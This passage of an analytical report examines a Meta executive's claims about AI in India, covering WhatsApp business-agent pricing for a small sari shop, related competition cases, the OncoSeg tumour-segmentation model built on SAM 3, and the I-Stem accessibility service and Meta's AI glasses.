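Meta charges $2 per million tokens worldwide for its own agent. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, and is often part of a word. Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) estimates that one reply uses 20,000 to 25,000 tokens and so costs 4 to 5 US cents, including delivery.

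Meta's example of a simple inquiry begins with "At what time do you open?" and uses about 80,000 tokens over four replies. The replies can account for only a tiny part of this. Most of the rest must be text that the agent processes out of the customer's view, such as the shop's information, the agent's instructions, the earlier messages and any reasoning the model writes before it answers. The owner therefore pays mainly for this hidden processing and can't easily predict the bill from the length of the chats.

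The bill could be higher for Indian languages. Many language models split Hindi or Tamil into more tokens than English for the same meaning, because their tokenizers were trained mostly on English text. If Meta's model does this too, a catalogue in Tamil would cost more to process than the same catalogue in English. Meta's sample questions are all in English.

For other replies, Meta charges per message, at a price that depends on the customer's country. In India, the price is ₹0.115 (Bhardwaj, 2026, *WhatsApp Business messages to become paid from October 1*). Each business number gets 1,000 of these replies free every month. Meta charges only businesses, though the news alarmed some ordinary WhatsApp users, who thought they would have to pay 14 paise a message. Small firms that use the WhatsApp Business app do not pay the October fees either, according to Kanchwala (2026, *WhatsApp To Start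 Charging For Messages From October 1*).

In June Meta said that businesses could start using the agent for free and would get it through paid subscriptions "in the coming months", with options for businesses of every size. Zuckerberg told investors in July that he eventually wanted to charge for it as Meta does for advertising, where "businesses only pay us when we achieve results for them". For a small shop that would be much safer than paying by the token, as long as the owner and Meta agree on which sales the agent caused.

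### A small shop's monthly bill

Suppose the sari shop has moved to the Platform. It has 500 customer conversations a month, and each needs four replies, or 2,000 in all. The table uses Meta's rates and its estimates of what other companies' AI costs. It assumes ₹90 to the dollar for illustration and excludes tax.

| Who replies | Cost of the AI | Delivery fee | Monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner or staff | None | ₹115 | ₹115, plus their time |
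| A simpler AI from another company | ₹3,600 | ₹115 | About ₹3,700 |
| Meta's agent | ₹7,200–9,000 | Included | ₹7,200–9,000 |
| A more advanced AI from another company | ₹16,200 | ₹115 | About ₹16,300 |

The delivery fee is so low because the first 1,000 replies are free and the other 1,000 cost ₹0.115 each. *How Much Does India Have To Pay For WhatsApp Messages* (Kanchwala, 2026) confirms both the allowance and the price. Past the allowance, a reply from Meta's agent costs 30 to 40 times as much as delivering a reply typed by a person.

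The agent's bill should be compared with the cost of paying a person to reply. If each reply takes a minute, 2,000 replies take about 33 hours. A shop assistant who earns ₹15,000 for a 200-hour month costs ₹75 an hour, or ₹2,500 for the 2,000 replies, which is about a third of the agent's bill. In a country where the assistant earned ten times as much, the agent would cost much less than the assistant. Meta sets its delivery fees market by market but charges one global rate for its agent, so businesses save the least where wages are lowest.

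A comparison with hourly wages leaves out that the agent can answer at midnight and serve twenty people at once during the wedding season. Whether these advantages justify the cost depends on how many extra sales they bring and how much the shop makes on each. Each conversation costs the shop ₹14 to ₹18. If one in ten leads to a sale that the shop would otherwise have lost, each extra sale costs ₹144 to ₹180. A shop that makes ₹500 on a sari still makes a good profit at that cost, while one that makes ₹40 on a box of incense loses money.

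Meta's September notice compared the price of its agent with those of a simpler and a more advanced AI from other companies, and the simpler one was cheaper than Meta's agent. Meta's main pricing page, updated two days later, keeps only the advanced one, which costs about twice as much as Meta's agent. The missing comparison matters to a shop like this, which may not need the most capable model to answer questions about stock and opening hours.

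Two other payment terms also suit small Indian shops poorly. Meta offers monthly invoicing only to businesses that qualify for credit, and the rest need a Visa or Mastercard. Many Indian shopkeepers pay through UPI or have only a card from RuPay, India's domestic network. Meta also bills Indian businesses only in rupees, but converts its dollar price at each day's exchange rate, so the agent costs more when the rupee weakens.

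When a customer starts a chat by tapping an ad, Meta delivers the business's other messages free for up to seven days but still charges full price for the agent.

The terms are more generous for eligible government bodies and non-profit organisations, which can keep sending replies written by staff or by other companies' AI free of charge until the end of 2027. A public health service in Malawi, for example, could answer patients without paying Meta for delivery, though it would still pay for any AI or staff it used.

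Large companies are the more obvious customers at these prices. On 28 September, Meta (2026) announced the Meta Enterprise Platform, a business that will sell AI to companies, and hired Chirantan "CJ" Desai to lead it. A day after the October results, Estrada (2026) reported in Fortune that Meta was counting on its models, agents and business tools to break into this market. The customer in the article's headline, *Meta's CFO Susan Li has a new AI customer in mind*, is "corporate America".

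### Rival AI services and the competition authorities

Every company that sells an AI for WhatsApp depends on Meta, which is also a competitor. Meta owns the app, decides who may use the Platform, sets the delivery fee and sells its own agent.

The October fee makes little difference in India for AI that answers a shop's customers. At ₹0.115, it adds about 6% to the estimated cost of a reply from a simpler AI. Meta could still raise the fee for its rivals, because it can change its rates every quarter with a month's notice.

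Visibility in WhatsApp's search may matter more to businesses than the fee. When Meta released its agent worldwide, it said people would soon be able to find "businesses powered by a Meta Business Agent" by typing their names into WhatsApp's search bar. If a shop that uses another company's agent is harder to find, its owner has a reason to switch to Meta's that is unrelated to price or quality.

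Meta has been much stricter with general assistants such as ChatGPT. In October 2025 it changed the Platform's terms to bar companies whose main product is a general AI assistant from 15 January 2026. A travel agency could still use AI to answer its own customers. OpenAI and Microsoft had to withdraw ChatGPT and Copilot from WhatsApp, where Meta AI remained available.

Italy's competition authority ordered Meta in December 2025 to suspend the new terms while it investigated, and the European Commission opened a case the same month. Brazil's authority, CADE, followed in January 2026 after complaints from the companies behind Luzia and Zapia, two assistants popular in Latin America. They worried that Meta could use its control of the region's main messaging app to win the market for assistants.

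Meta replied that it had built the Platform for businesses to serve their customers, and that general assistants put a load on it that it was not designed to handle. That argument supports charging heavy users more, and Meta has since moved in that direction with a separate pricing policy for AI providers, which took effect on 16 February 2026 and was revised in May. Meta also argued that AI companies can reach people in other ways, including through app stores and their own websites. This argument is weaker in countries where many people have cheap phones with little storage and do almost everything in WhatsApp than in countries where people readily install new apps.

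India's best-known case against WhatsApp concerns its 2021 privacy policy. WhatsApp told users to accept the policy, which allowed more data sharing with Meta's other companies, or stop using the app. In November 2024 the Competition Commission of India ruled that WhatsApp had abused its dominance. It fined Meta ₹213 crore, about $25 million, and banned WhatsApp for five years from sharing user data for advertising. Meta responded that the policy had not changed the privacy of personal messages. A year later an appeals tribunal lifted the ban but upheld the fine, and the dispute went to the Supreme Court. By May 2026 WhatsApp had told the court that it would comply with the Commission's directions on data sharing, according to IBTimes India.

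The case began before business agents existed, but the agents raise the same issue. Meta's agent has to process customers' messages to answer them, and summarise many of these chats to brief the owner. Meta has not explained where its promised "competitive intelligence" would come from. If it draws on conversations at other businesses, the owner of the sari shop and her competitor across the street could each learn what the other's customers are asking for.

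## Cancer imaging and crop images: research built on Meta's segmentation model

Wang's medical example was OncoSeg, which researchers at Ashoka University, north of Delhi, built from Meta's open-weight SAM 3 and published for anyone to try. It outlines tumours and organs, as Wang described, but it scores low on many CT scans like those used in radiotherapy and is not cleared for clinical use.

### Outlining a tumour and diagnosing it

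A segmentation model might colour in every pixel of the liver on a CT scan, and a program could then calculate the liver's volume. Detection is coarser, showing only that something is present and roughly where, usually with a box. Diagnosis means judging what the thing is. A model can trace a breast lump perfectly without indicating whether it is cancer, which a pathologist usually determines by examining a tissue sample.

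Wang said OncoSeg speeds up the "identification and segmentation" of tumours. In the version that researchers can install, the doctor does most of the identifying by clicking on a suspicious spot or drawing a box around it, and the model then outlines it.

Outlines matter most in radiotherapy. The treatment machine aims radiation at the tumour from several directions, and the planning software needs the exact outline of the tumour. It also needs the outlines of organs at risk, the healthy organs close enough to receive a harmful dose, such as the spinal cord. According to *Onco-Seg*, the preprint on the model by Makani, Agrawal and Agrawal, a bad outline results in too little radiation to part of the tumour or too much to healthy tissue. Some newer machines take an MRI scan at each session, and Blöcker (2026) notes that this requires a new outline of the tumour every day.

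### How SAM 3 finds an object

SAM 3 is the third version of Meta's Segment Anything Model. Earlier versions needed a click or a box for each object. As Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, explain, the new version also accepts a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", or a box around one example, and outlines every matching object in the picture. It works roughly like this:

1. An image encoder turns the picture into a grid of numbers that describe its contents, and a text encoder does the same for the phrase.
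2. The model combines the two, so that its description of each part of the picture reflects what the user asked for.
3. A detector makes up to 200 guesses at where matching objects are and scores each one. Separately, it estimates whether the picture contains the thing at all, and multiplies the two scores.
4. For each guess, another part of the model draws a mask, which is the set of pixels that belong to the object.
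5. In a video, a tracker carries the masks from frame to frame while the detector looks for new objects.

The multiplication in step 3 reduces false alarms. Suppose a dark patch scores 0.9 as the best match for "tumour", but the model estimates only a 0.1 chance that the image contains any tumour. The final score is 0.09, and a program that ignores everything below 0.5 will outline nothing. This is useful in medicine, where most slices of a scan contain no tumour.

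SAM 3 scored 54.1 on Meta's main test, which covers everyday images and a wide range of phrases. The strongest earlier system scored 24.6, and people scored 72.8. The model takes 30 milliseconds to process a picture containing over 100 objects on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip. Meta planned to use it for video editing in its own apps.

### "Billions of natural images"

Wang described SAM 3 as trained on billions of natural images, which fairly describes its first training stage. In that stage, the two encoders learned to match pictures with text from 5.4 billion image-text pairs. This taught the model what things look like, but the stage used no outlines.

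Meta used far fewer images to train SAM 3 to outline objects. The main dataset has 5.2 million images with high-quality annotations, including 52 million masks. An AI model proposed phrases for each image, and SAM 3 proposed masks. People and other AI models then checked the results, and people corrected the difficult cases. Meta added a second dataset of 1.4 billion masks, which AI labelled without human help.

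The phrase "billions of natural images" also appears on the model's project page, inventcures' *Onco-Seg*. The developers last updated the page in January, so Wang's description may have come from there.

SAM 3 was trained mainly on ordinary pictures, and Carion and colleagues list medical terms among the concepts it handles poorly before fine-tuning. They also found that fine-tuning with ten examples raised its score for locating objects from 15.2 to 36.5 on a group of specialised image collections. The Ashoka researchers relied on this adaptability.

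### How the Ashoka researchers adapted it

Ashish Makani and Anurag Agrawal work at Ashoka's Koita Centre for Digital Health, and Anjali Agrawal works at Teleradsol, an Indian company. They left most of SAM 3 unchanged and trained about 42 million parameters, 5% of the total, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

A layer of the model contains a large grid of numbers, *W*. LoRA leaves *W* unchanged and adds a correction, *BA*, so the layer uses *W* + *BA*. *B* is a tall, narrow grid, *A* is a short, wide one, and multiplying them gives a grid the same size as *W*. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. In OncoSeg, *B* is 16 columns wide and *A* is 16 rows tall, so together they would hold only 32,000. This saves so much memory that the researchers could train the model on four rented RTX 4090s, graphics cards that Nvidia sells to gamers.

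The researchers also had to adapt medical scans to SAM 3, which was designed for photographs. The model takes three colour channels, but the brain scans had four MRI images of each slice, so the researchers dropped one image per slice.

The training data came from 35 public datasets with 98,154 cases. They cover cancers of the brain, breast, liver, lung, colon and other organs, and eight types of imaging, including CT, MRI, ultrasound and X-ray. Multi-organ CT scans and chest X-rays together make up 71% of the cases, so the total is a poor guide to how many tumours the model was trained on.

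### The Dice score

Researchers usually judge an outline by its Dice score, which measures how far it overlaps with an expert's. If *A* is the set of pixels the model marked and *B* is the set the expert marked, the score is

2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

where |*A* ∩ *B*| is the number of pixels that both marked. Suppose the expert marks 100 pixels as tumour, the model marks 80, and 72 pixels are in both sets. The score is 2 × 72 / (80 + 100), or 0.8. Identical outlines score 1 and outlines with no overlap score 0.

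Small objects are harder to score well on. A model that outlines a 30-by-30-pixel square perfectly but places it one pixel too far left scores 0.97. The same error with a 3-by-3-pixel square gives 0.67. The score also weights all pixels equally, although an error beside the spinal cord can do more harm than one elsewhere.

### OncoSeg's results

Makani and colleagues tested OncoSeg on 12 public collections of images.

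| Collection | What the model outlines | Type of image | Dice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BUSI | Breast lumps | Ultrasound | 0.752 |
| Hyper-Kvasir | Bowel polyps | Endoscopy | 0.714 |
| Kvasir-SEG | Bowel polyps | Endoscopy | 0.714 |
| ISIC 2018 | Skin lesions | Close-up photographs | 0.680 |
| LiTS | Liver | CT | 0.641 |
| 3D-IRCADb | Liver | CT | 0.621 |
| PROMISE12 | Prostate | MRI | 0.495 |
| MSD Colon | Colon cancer | CT | 0.330 |
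| BTCV | 13 organs | CT | 0.303 |
| LNDb | Lung nodules | CT | 0.264 |
| MSD Pancreas | Pancreas | CT | 0.239 |
| AutoPET-III | Active tumours | PET-CT | 0.215 |

The four highest scores come from ultrasound, endoscopy and skin photographs, but doctors plan most radiotherapy on CT scans. The test closest to Wang's "at-risk organs" is BTCV, where the model had to tell 13 organs apart and scored 0.303. Even on breast ultrasound, it did better on benign lumps (0.807) than on malignant ones (0.638), which tend to have irregular, spiky edges.

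Some of these scores may also be too high. LiTS, ISIC, Kvasir-SEG, MSD Colon and MSD Pancreas all supplied both training and test images, and the preprint does not say whether the final tests used only images left out of training. The scores for the two polyp collections are identical, as is the spread of their results, which suggests that both tests used the same images.

The preprint mainly compares OncoSeg with nnU-Net, a program that builds a specialised segmentation network for each dataset. Makani and colleagues put nnU-Net at about 0.70 on LiTS, not far above OncoSeg's 0.641. But they describe their own result as liver segmentation, and the liver is a large organ that good software outlines easily. *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts* (2026) reports 0.943 for nnU-Net on the liver and 0.853 for a SAM model with no medical training.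 A score of 0.70 looks more like one for tumours inside the liver. If OncoSeg's score is for the whole organ, OncoSeg is much further behind nnU-Net than the preprint suggests.

The preprint also doesn't report how SAM 3 did on these images before fine-tuning, so it's hard to tell how much the Ashoka team improved it. *MedSAM3* (2025), a separate attempt to adapt the model to medicine, reports that untuned SAM 3 scored 0.137 on LiTS and 0.611 on PROMISE12. OncoSeg scored far higher on LiTS but lower on PROMISE12, though the comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different scans and prompts.

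None of the 12 collections comes from India. Scanners, settings and patients vary between hospitals, and a model can fail when any of them changes. In *When AI that Works in Delhi Fails in Sonipat*, Suvrankar Datta, a fellow at the same Ashoka centre, describes this as a recurring problem in health AI. Delhi and Sonipat are less than 50 kilometres apart. The OncoSeg preprint recommends testing the model on a hospital's own data before clinical use.

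### From hours to seconds

Wang compared hours of manual work with seconds for OncoSeg, but these times are for different tasks. According to inventcures, radiation oncologists spend two to four hours per patient outlining more than 30 organs at risk. OncoSeg's computing time of under a second is for a single structure, such as the liver, which takes a radiologist several minutes to outline by hand. For the full set of organs, Makani and colleagues give a computing time of two to five minutes.

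A like-for-like comparison is therefore several minutes by hand against under a second by computer for one organ, or hours against a few minutes for all of them. Either would be a large saving if no work remained after the computer finished.

The preprint requires a doctor to check every outline slice by slice and correct any errors. An accurate outline may need only a glance, but correcting one with a Dice score of 0.3 could take as long as drawing it from scratch.

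The project page claims time savings of 80–90% in radiotherapy, which would cut two to four hours to between 12 and 48 minutes, but it cites no timing study. The preprint makes a more cautious claim, that any gain depends on accuracy and how well the software fits into a clinic's routine.

Preparing the prompts for a model also takes time. Zhang, Guo and Wan tested U-SAM, another adaptation of Meta's segmentation models, on CT scans of rectal cancer. The model computed an outline in 3 seconds, but obtaining its prompts took about 5 minutes.

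A convincing test would have the same doctors prepare treatment plans with and without OncoSeg, and time them from opening the scan to approving the last outline. Other doctors would then judge the outlines without knowing which method produced them.

No such trial of OncoSeg appears to exist. The preprint lists testing at several hospitals as future work and mentions possible clearance in the United States or Europe, but not approval by India's regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation. The project page still has the heading "Clinical Deployment Ready" and describes Dice scores above 0.65 as suitable for supporting clinical decisions. Only four of the 12 collections score above 0.65, and none of the four consists of CT or MRI scans.

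The Ashoka centre may be well placed to run a proper test. Koita Centre for Digital Health's *A New Oncology Partnership of National Significance* (2026) reports that the head of the Indian Council of Medical Research announced a cancer AI partnership at the summit three days before Wang spoke there. The partners include the centre, the government's IndiaAI programme and the National Cancer Grid, a network of cancer hospitals that treat the patients such a test would need.

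### General models and specialised ones

OncoSeg's difficulties are common among similar models. In *Robustness Evaluation*, untuned SAM came close to nnU-Net on the spleen, a compact organ, scoring 0.914 against 0.963. On brain tumours it scored 0.515 against 0.874, often because it included the swelling around the tumour. *MedSAM3* reports that untuned SAM 3 trailed the best specialised model on all four of its collections of 3D scans. On one, which shows stroke damage, it scored 0.303 against 0.772.

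Tumours vary in size, shape and texture, and many have edges that are hard to distinguish from the surrounding tissue. A scan is a stack of slices, and a model that outlines each slice separately can miss how the tumour continues from one to the next. To address this, *Segment Any Tumour* (2025) presents a model that processes the whole stack at once.

OncoSeg's plug-in takes a simpler approach. The user outlines the tumour on one slice, and the software uses the centre of that outline as the click point on the other slices. This should work for a round tumour, but the centre of a crescent-shaped one can lie outside the tumour.

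Better adaptation can close some of the gap. *SAMRI-3D* (2026) adapts the previous version, SAM 2, to three-dimensional MRI scans. It scored 0.79 on eight datasets that were not used in its training, about the same as on those that were. *TAGS* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) adapts a SAM model to segment tumours and reports better results than nnU-Net, a specialised network.

Many of these tests are easier than clinical work. *How Does SAM-3 Adapt?* (2026), for example, compares ways of fine-tuning SAM 3 and gives the model a box derived from the correct outline of each structure. This is common practice and allows a fair comparison between methods, but a busy doctor would draw a less exact box, and a doctor who missed a tumour would not draw one at all.

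A general model is most attractive to hospitals with few labelled scans, including many in the Global South. PYCAD, a medical imaging company, summarised an August 2026 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned MedSAM3 with just ten scans. On CT scans of the heart's left ventricle, it scored 0.909, close to the 0.943 of a competition winner trained on 86 cases. On MRI scans of the right ventricle, it scored only 0.637, compared with 0.914. For the liver, kidneys and spleen, PYCAD advises using existing specialised models.

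Ten scans may be enough for a useful first version, but only for some organs. Computing power can be another obstacle. *The Cost of Consistency*, a 2026 conference presentation on adapting SAM 3 to three-dimensional scans, reports that one design ran out of memory on 16-gigabyte graphics cards and recommends that laboratories with limited resources work on lighter networks instead.

These findings support a narrower version of Wang's case. Meta's release let a small team in Sonipat build and share a medical model within about two months, without needing Meta's permission or a large computing budget. Other groups did the same, including Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Medical SAM3*. But a hospital choosing software today would often get more accurate results from a specialised model.

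### The crop example

Wang's crop example appears in the transcripts as "AgriPoint", which is probably a mishearing of Agerpoint, an American company that makes software for measuring plants. No public statement from Meta appears to confirm this. If the match is right, the example did not come from India. Agerpoint's *Reshaping how field data is captured, analyzed and managed* lists Bayer, Mars and the US Department of Agriculture among the company's customers.

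Agerpoint's app turns phone recordings of crops and trees into three-dimensional models. The company's *Unlock new levels of detail, accuracy and scalability* lists what the software measures from these models, including canopy size, trunk diameter, fruit count and the presence of disease. Of these, detecting disease is the closest to Wang's description.

Leaf masks could help to measure disease. If a leaf covers 40,000 pixels and its brown spots cover 3,000, then 7.5% of the leaf is damaged, and a farmer can repeat the measurement a week later to see whether the damage is spreading. As with a tumour, the outline does not identify the cause. A fungus and a lack of potassium can both turn leaves brown, so a farmer could waste money spraying fungicide on a plant that needs potassium.

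Photographs of leaves resemble SAM 3's training images much more than CT scans do, so the model should need less adaptation for this work. But there appear to be no public field results from Agerpoint's use of it, on either the accuracy of the leaf outlines or their effect on farmers' harvests and costs.

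## Accessibility tools for people with disabilities

I-Stem, spelled "iSTEM" in the transcripts, is an Indian non-profit that converts textbooks and other documents into formats blind people can use. It also helps people with disabilities look for work. Meta has given it a grant, which Wang did not mention, but no public description of its technology mentions a Meta model. Its published results are small compared with the problem Wang described, and no one appears to have independently evaluated its tools.

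### The 20 million figure

Wang introduced I-Stem by saying that more than 20 million people with disabilities in India were "locked out of education, jobs, and digital services". Official statistics support a number of that size for all people with disabilities in India, but not for those who are locked out.

India's 2011 census counted 26.8 million people with disabilities, or 2.21% of the population, according to Factly's *Persons With Disabilities Make up More Than 2% of India's Population*. A national survey in 2018 put the share at 2.3%. Both figures may be far too low, because the result depends heavily on how surveyors define disability. IndiaAI's *AI for accessibility*, a government casebook prepared for the summit, puts the worldwide share at nearly 16%. At that rate, about 190 million Indians would have had a disability in 2011.

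The number who are excluded is harder to establish. MoSPI's *Disabled persons in India 2016* (2016), a profile by India's statistics ministry, reports that 61% of disabled people aged 5 to 19 were in education. According to The Hindu, that was 4.02 million out of 6.57 million, which leaves 2.55 million out of education. But attendance for the whole population of that age was only 71%, and at that rate about 1.9 million of the disabled people would still have been out of education.

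*Disabled Persons in India* (2016), from the People's Archive of Rural India, reports that 36% of disabled people had a job and that 46% of those without one were aged 15 to 59. That is about 7.9 million working-age people without a job, including students and people who ran a household.

The two groups total about 10.4 million, with some teenagers counted twice. Population growth since 2011 might add a fifth. Wang's figure would therefore have to include many others, such as adults who missed school as children or people who can't use digital services, a group none of these sources covers.

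He may have taken the number from I-Stem or people connected with it. MIT Solve's *NClude*, a competition entry for I-Stem's main programme, states that digital and AI-driven barriers have left over 20 million working-age Indians with disabilities unemployed. That is not plausible as a count of the unemployed. In the 2018 survey by NSO, India's national statistical office, 23.8% of disabled people aged 15 and over were in the labour force and 22.8% had work, so only about 1% were unemployed in the official sense of wanting work and having none. Many of the others may have given up looking, which is also a form of exclusion, but physical barriers such as steps at a factory gate can cause that as easily as a badly designed website.

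### Who runs I-Stem and whom it serves

Kartik Sawhney, Akashdeep Bansal, Shakul Raj Sonker and Sunil Choudhary founded I-Stem, according to *I-STEM*, a profile by the start-up incubator iTIC IIT Hyderabad. The name stands for Inclusive Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics. In *I-Stem*, Sawhney (2020) recalled that when he was looking for an engineering course in 2012, very few Indian universities had experience supporting a blind student. In the United States he found dedicated disability offices, but their staff still did most of the work by hand.

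The incubator dates I-Stem to October 2019, while Fast Forward's *Tech Nonprofit Job Board* gives 2017. Both may be right, because Microsoft's *Increasing access to education for people with disabilities* reports that I-Stem began as a self-advocacy group for blind people interested in science.

I-Stem's main users are blind or have low vision, though it also makes audio and video accessible to deaf people. *I-Stem*, a profile by the mobile industry association GSMA, lists two grants that changed how people reach the service. A 2021 grant paid for a mobile app, and an April 2024 grant paid for a voice interface in local languages, available through WhatsApp and an automated phone line.

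This interface makes the service "voice-first" because users can speak their requests and hear the answers. The phone line matters most for people without a smartphone or a reliable internet connection, since they can call from any telephone. It also makes the service depend on speech recognition, which is less accurate in some Indian languages than in others.

### From a scanned page to speech or braille

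A scanned textbook page is a photograph. A screen reader, the program that reads a computer's or phone's display aloud, finds no words in it. Suppose the page comes from a physics book and has two columns of text, a formula and a circuit diagram. Public descriptions of I-Stem's tools suggest roughly this sequence:

1. Text recognition software finds the letters in the image and turns them into text. I-Stem has used Microsoft's Azure service for this.
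2. I-Stem's own models work out the layout, including headings, columns and tables. Without this step, the software might read straight across the page and join half a sentence about voltage to half a sentence about magnets.
3. A language model turns the formula into words, following the way Indian teachers read mathematics aloud.
4. A vision model writes a description of the diagram. Its instructions tell it to expect science teaching material.
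5. A person compares the result with the page and corrects it, for example where the software has missed a table.
6. The user receives the page in an accessible format. A synthetic voice can read it, or a braille display can raise pins under the fingers. In tagged text, hidden labels mark headings and table cells, so a student can jump to a section instead of listening from the top.

I-Stem built the tools for formulas and diagrams as separate web applications for the Samarthanam Trust, an Indian charity. I-Stem's main app may not include them.

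Formulas are difficult because ordinary speech leaves out the brackets. "X squared over x plus one" could mean x²/(x + 1) or x²/x + 1. If x is 2, the first equals 4/3 and the second equals 3. A good spoken version has to mark where the fraction ends, using words the student's teacher also uses.

Diagrams pose a different problem because an accurate description can still be useless. For example, "A battery connected to two resistors" leaves out whether the resistors are in series or in parallel, which is probably what the exercise is about. Samarthanam Trust's *Content Accessibility for the Blind* lists electronics and mechanics among the subjects where the tool has trouble. Both tools also work mainly in English, a serious limit for students at schools that teach in Hindi or Tamil.

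UNICEF's *I-Stem* reports that institutions that now convert documents by hand can save up to 70% of the cost. How much a college saves will depend on how much correcting remains at step 5.

Other Indian tools do similar work, and at least one is reportedly used much more widely. The IndiaAI casebook has 18 entries, selected from more than 80 submissions. I-Stem is not among them, but Kibo, a device shaped like a table lamp that reads printed and handwritten pages aloud, is. Its maker, Trestle Labs, reports more than 200,000 beneficiaries and over 850 institutions in at least 12 countries. SMARTON, a reading app with optional glasses, has 15,000 users and supports ten Indian languages. Kibo is probably the better evidence that such technology can spread through India and other parts of the Global South, but the casebook gives no error rates for either product.

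### Errors a blind reader cannot see

A blind student who hears a strange sentence usually can't check it against the original page, as a sighted student could, and must judge the converted version by whether it makes sense.

Listeners can catch some text-recognition errors. If software recognises 99% of characters correctly, a page of 2,000 characters still contains 20 errors, many of which produce nonsense words that a listener will notice. But an equation missing a minus sign still sounds valid even though it gives the wrong answer, and a medicine label misread as "5 mg" instead of "0.5 mg" sounds just as sensible as the original. Generative models add to the danger because they can fill an unreadable patch with plausible text where older software would have produced gibberish.

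The casebook's reviewers looked for user studies and measurements, but its entries mostly report user satisfaction and reach. More than 100 visually impaired people in India tried NeuroDrishti, a pair of AI glasses, over two-week periods and reported more confidence and independence. Five people tested the headset for AiSee, a Singaporean headphone with a camera, and eight tested its app. Neither entry reports how often the AI described something wrongly, and users who had not noticed the errors would also feel confident. Georgia Tech (2026) reports that developers often leave blind and visually impaired people out of the design process.

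A human check is the strongest safeguard, and I-Stem already has one. It makes sense for a textbook that thousands of students will use, but for a bank letter it is slow and exposes the reader's finances to a stranger. Software can do part of the checking by running two different recognition programs and warning the reader where they disagree. Asking the same model twice protects less, because it may repeat its mistake. A reader can also ask to hear figures digit by digit, with every sign and decimal point, or photograph the page again from another angle.

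I-Stem may already have the data for an error rate, because its reviewers correct the software's mistakes in an online portal. It could publish the number of corrections per page, separated by language and type of content, with little extra work. The count would leave out errors the reviewers missed, but students could use it to judge whether to trust tables less than paragraphs.

### Career guidance

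NClude, I-Stem's main programme, has three parts. A career coach discusses a person's interests and suggests jobs, a tutor teaches the skills, and an agent fills in applications and government forms, even on websites that don't work with a screen reader.

For example, a blind commerce graduate in Nagpur might call the phone line and say she likes working with numbers. The coach compares her interests, skills and accessibility needs with data about jobs, and draws on the experiences of disabled people who already do such work. It might suggest payroll and explain how a blind payroll clerk handles spreadsheets. A general chatbot could also suggest payroll, but might lack information on whether the usual software works with a screen reader.

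Basing the advice on people already in work keeps it realistic but can also narrow it. If NClude's stories come mostly from blind professionals in call centres or teaching, the coach may steer the next generation towards the same jobs. The agent also poses a risk because the graduate can't easily check what it entered on a form she couldn't read. The tutor partly addresses this kind of risk with prompts that explain what the AI is doing and where it may fail.

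### Users and jobs

GSMA reports just over 31,000 users of I-Stem's mobile app, or a little more than one for every thousand disabled people counted in India's 2011 census. Nearly 9,000 of the users (about 29%) are women, although women made up about 44% of disabled Indians in 2011. NClude had over 2,000 users, according to ISDM's *Nclude* (2025).

Fast Forward credits I-Stem with "10,000 jobs accessed", but the MIT Solve entry shows that this refers to applications. According to the entry, users submitted over 10,000 applications and got about 600 jobs, roughly one for every 17 applications. They earned over $150,000 in total, or about $250 a job. At ₹90 to the dollar, that is ₹22,500, six weeks' pay for someone who earns ₹15,000 a month. Many of the jobs may therefore have been short or part-time, unless the total covers only the first weeks of each.

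Six hundred jobs are still worth having, and some users applied for work on their own for the first time. But there is no comparison with similar job seekers who did not use NClude, some of whom would also have found work.

Better access to job applications also does not change how employers screen applicants. *TechnoAbleism in India's AI Moment* (Singit, 2026), published two days before Wang's speech, argues that accessibility alone does not ensure inclusion. For example, the MIT Solve entry describes automated hiring software that disproportionately screens out young people with disabilities. An agent that helps a blind applicant submit 50 forms is of little use if such software rejects them all.

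### Meta's grant and the missing model

Meta's connection with I-Stem is financial. According to GSMA, Meta and The/Nudge Institute, an Indian non-profit, gave I-Stem a grant in February 2025 to expand its existing AI service and test a new one. AIC NCore Developmental Impact Foundation's *Pragati* (2025) lists I-Stem in the first group of nine organisations supported by Meta's programme. Each received ₹4 million to ₹15 million (about $44,000 to $167,000), according to The/Nudge Institute. The amount I-Stem received is not public.

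Wang cited I-Stem at the summit as an example of India's "world-class developers" but did not mention that a Meta grant had paid for some of their work. To Meta's credit, the grant helped a useful service grow, but it also means Wang was praising a project Meta had chosen to fund.

The programme promotes open-source AI, so I-Stem may well use one of the language models Meta has released for download, but no public account confirms this. The accounts name Microsoft's Azure for text recognition and otherwise refer only to "vision foundational models" and large language models. I-Stem therefore can't serve as evidence of what Meta's models do for disabled people, whereas OncoSeg can for cancer imaging.

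The/Nudge Institute barred grant recipients from using the funded product commercially. That protects users from charges, but it leaves the product dependent on further grants or income from I-Stem's other services.

### Meta's AI glasses in India

Wang mentioned glasses only as a future means of live translation, but Meta also promotes its current glasses as an aid for disabled people. A blind wearer can ask what a menu says, and the glasses photograph it and speak the answer. IndiaAI's *Meta AI Glasses* also describes an option that connects the wearer through the service Be My Eyes to a sighted volunteer, who can catch the AI's mistakes if the wearer asks for help.

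Meta launched the first Ray-Ban Meta glasses in India in May 2025, starting at ₹29,900 (Meta, 2025). The second generation followed in December, starting at ₹39,900, more than two and a half months' pay for someone earning ₹15,000 a month. With that release, Meta (2025) announced that wearers could use the assistant fully in Hindi. Meta's product page lists 20 languages for live translation, including English and Hindi but no other Indian language. A blind Tamil speaker who knows neither Hindi nor English may get little from the glasses.

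Accounts of people using the glasses come from other sources. In Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are "Changing the Game" for Disabled People* (2026), a man describes having the glasses read him the menu at dinner with his wife, and Noah Currier, an American veteran who cannot use his hands, takes photographs by voice. Meta's entry in the IndiaAI casebook also features Currier, along with rehabilitation centres for blind veterans in the United States, but describes no disabled user in India. Its one Indian example is a trial of UPI payments under ₹1,000, in which the wearer looks at a QR code and tells the glasses to pay. This could help a blind shopper if the glasses first read out the amount and the recipient's name.

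Blind people may prefer other devices to smart glasses. After more than 50 research conversations, AiSee's developers concluded that most visually impaired people did not want smart glasses because they already wore headphones comfortably. The company sells headphones, so it had a commercial interest in that conclusion. In rural India, internet access may matter more than the shape of the device. PathPal, an Indian device in the same casebook, reads text, recognises banknotes and vibrates to warn of steps and holes, all without an internet connection.

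## Open speech recognition models and Indian language datasets

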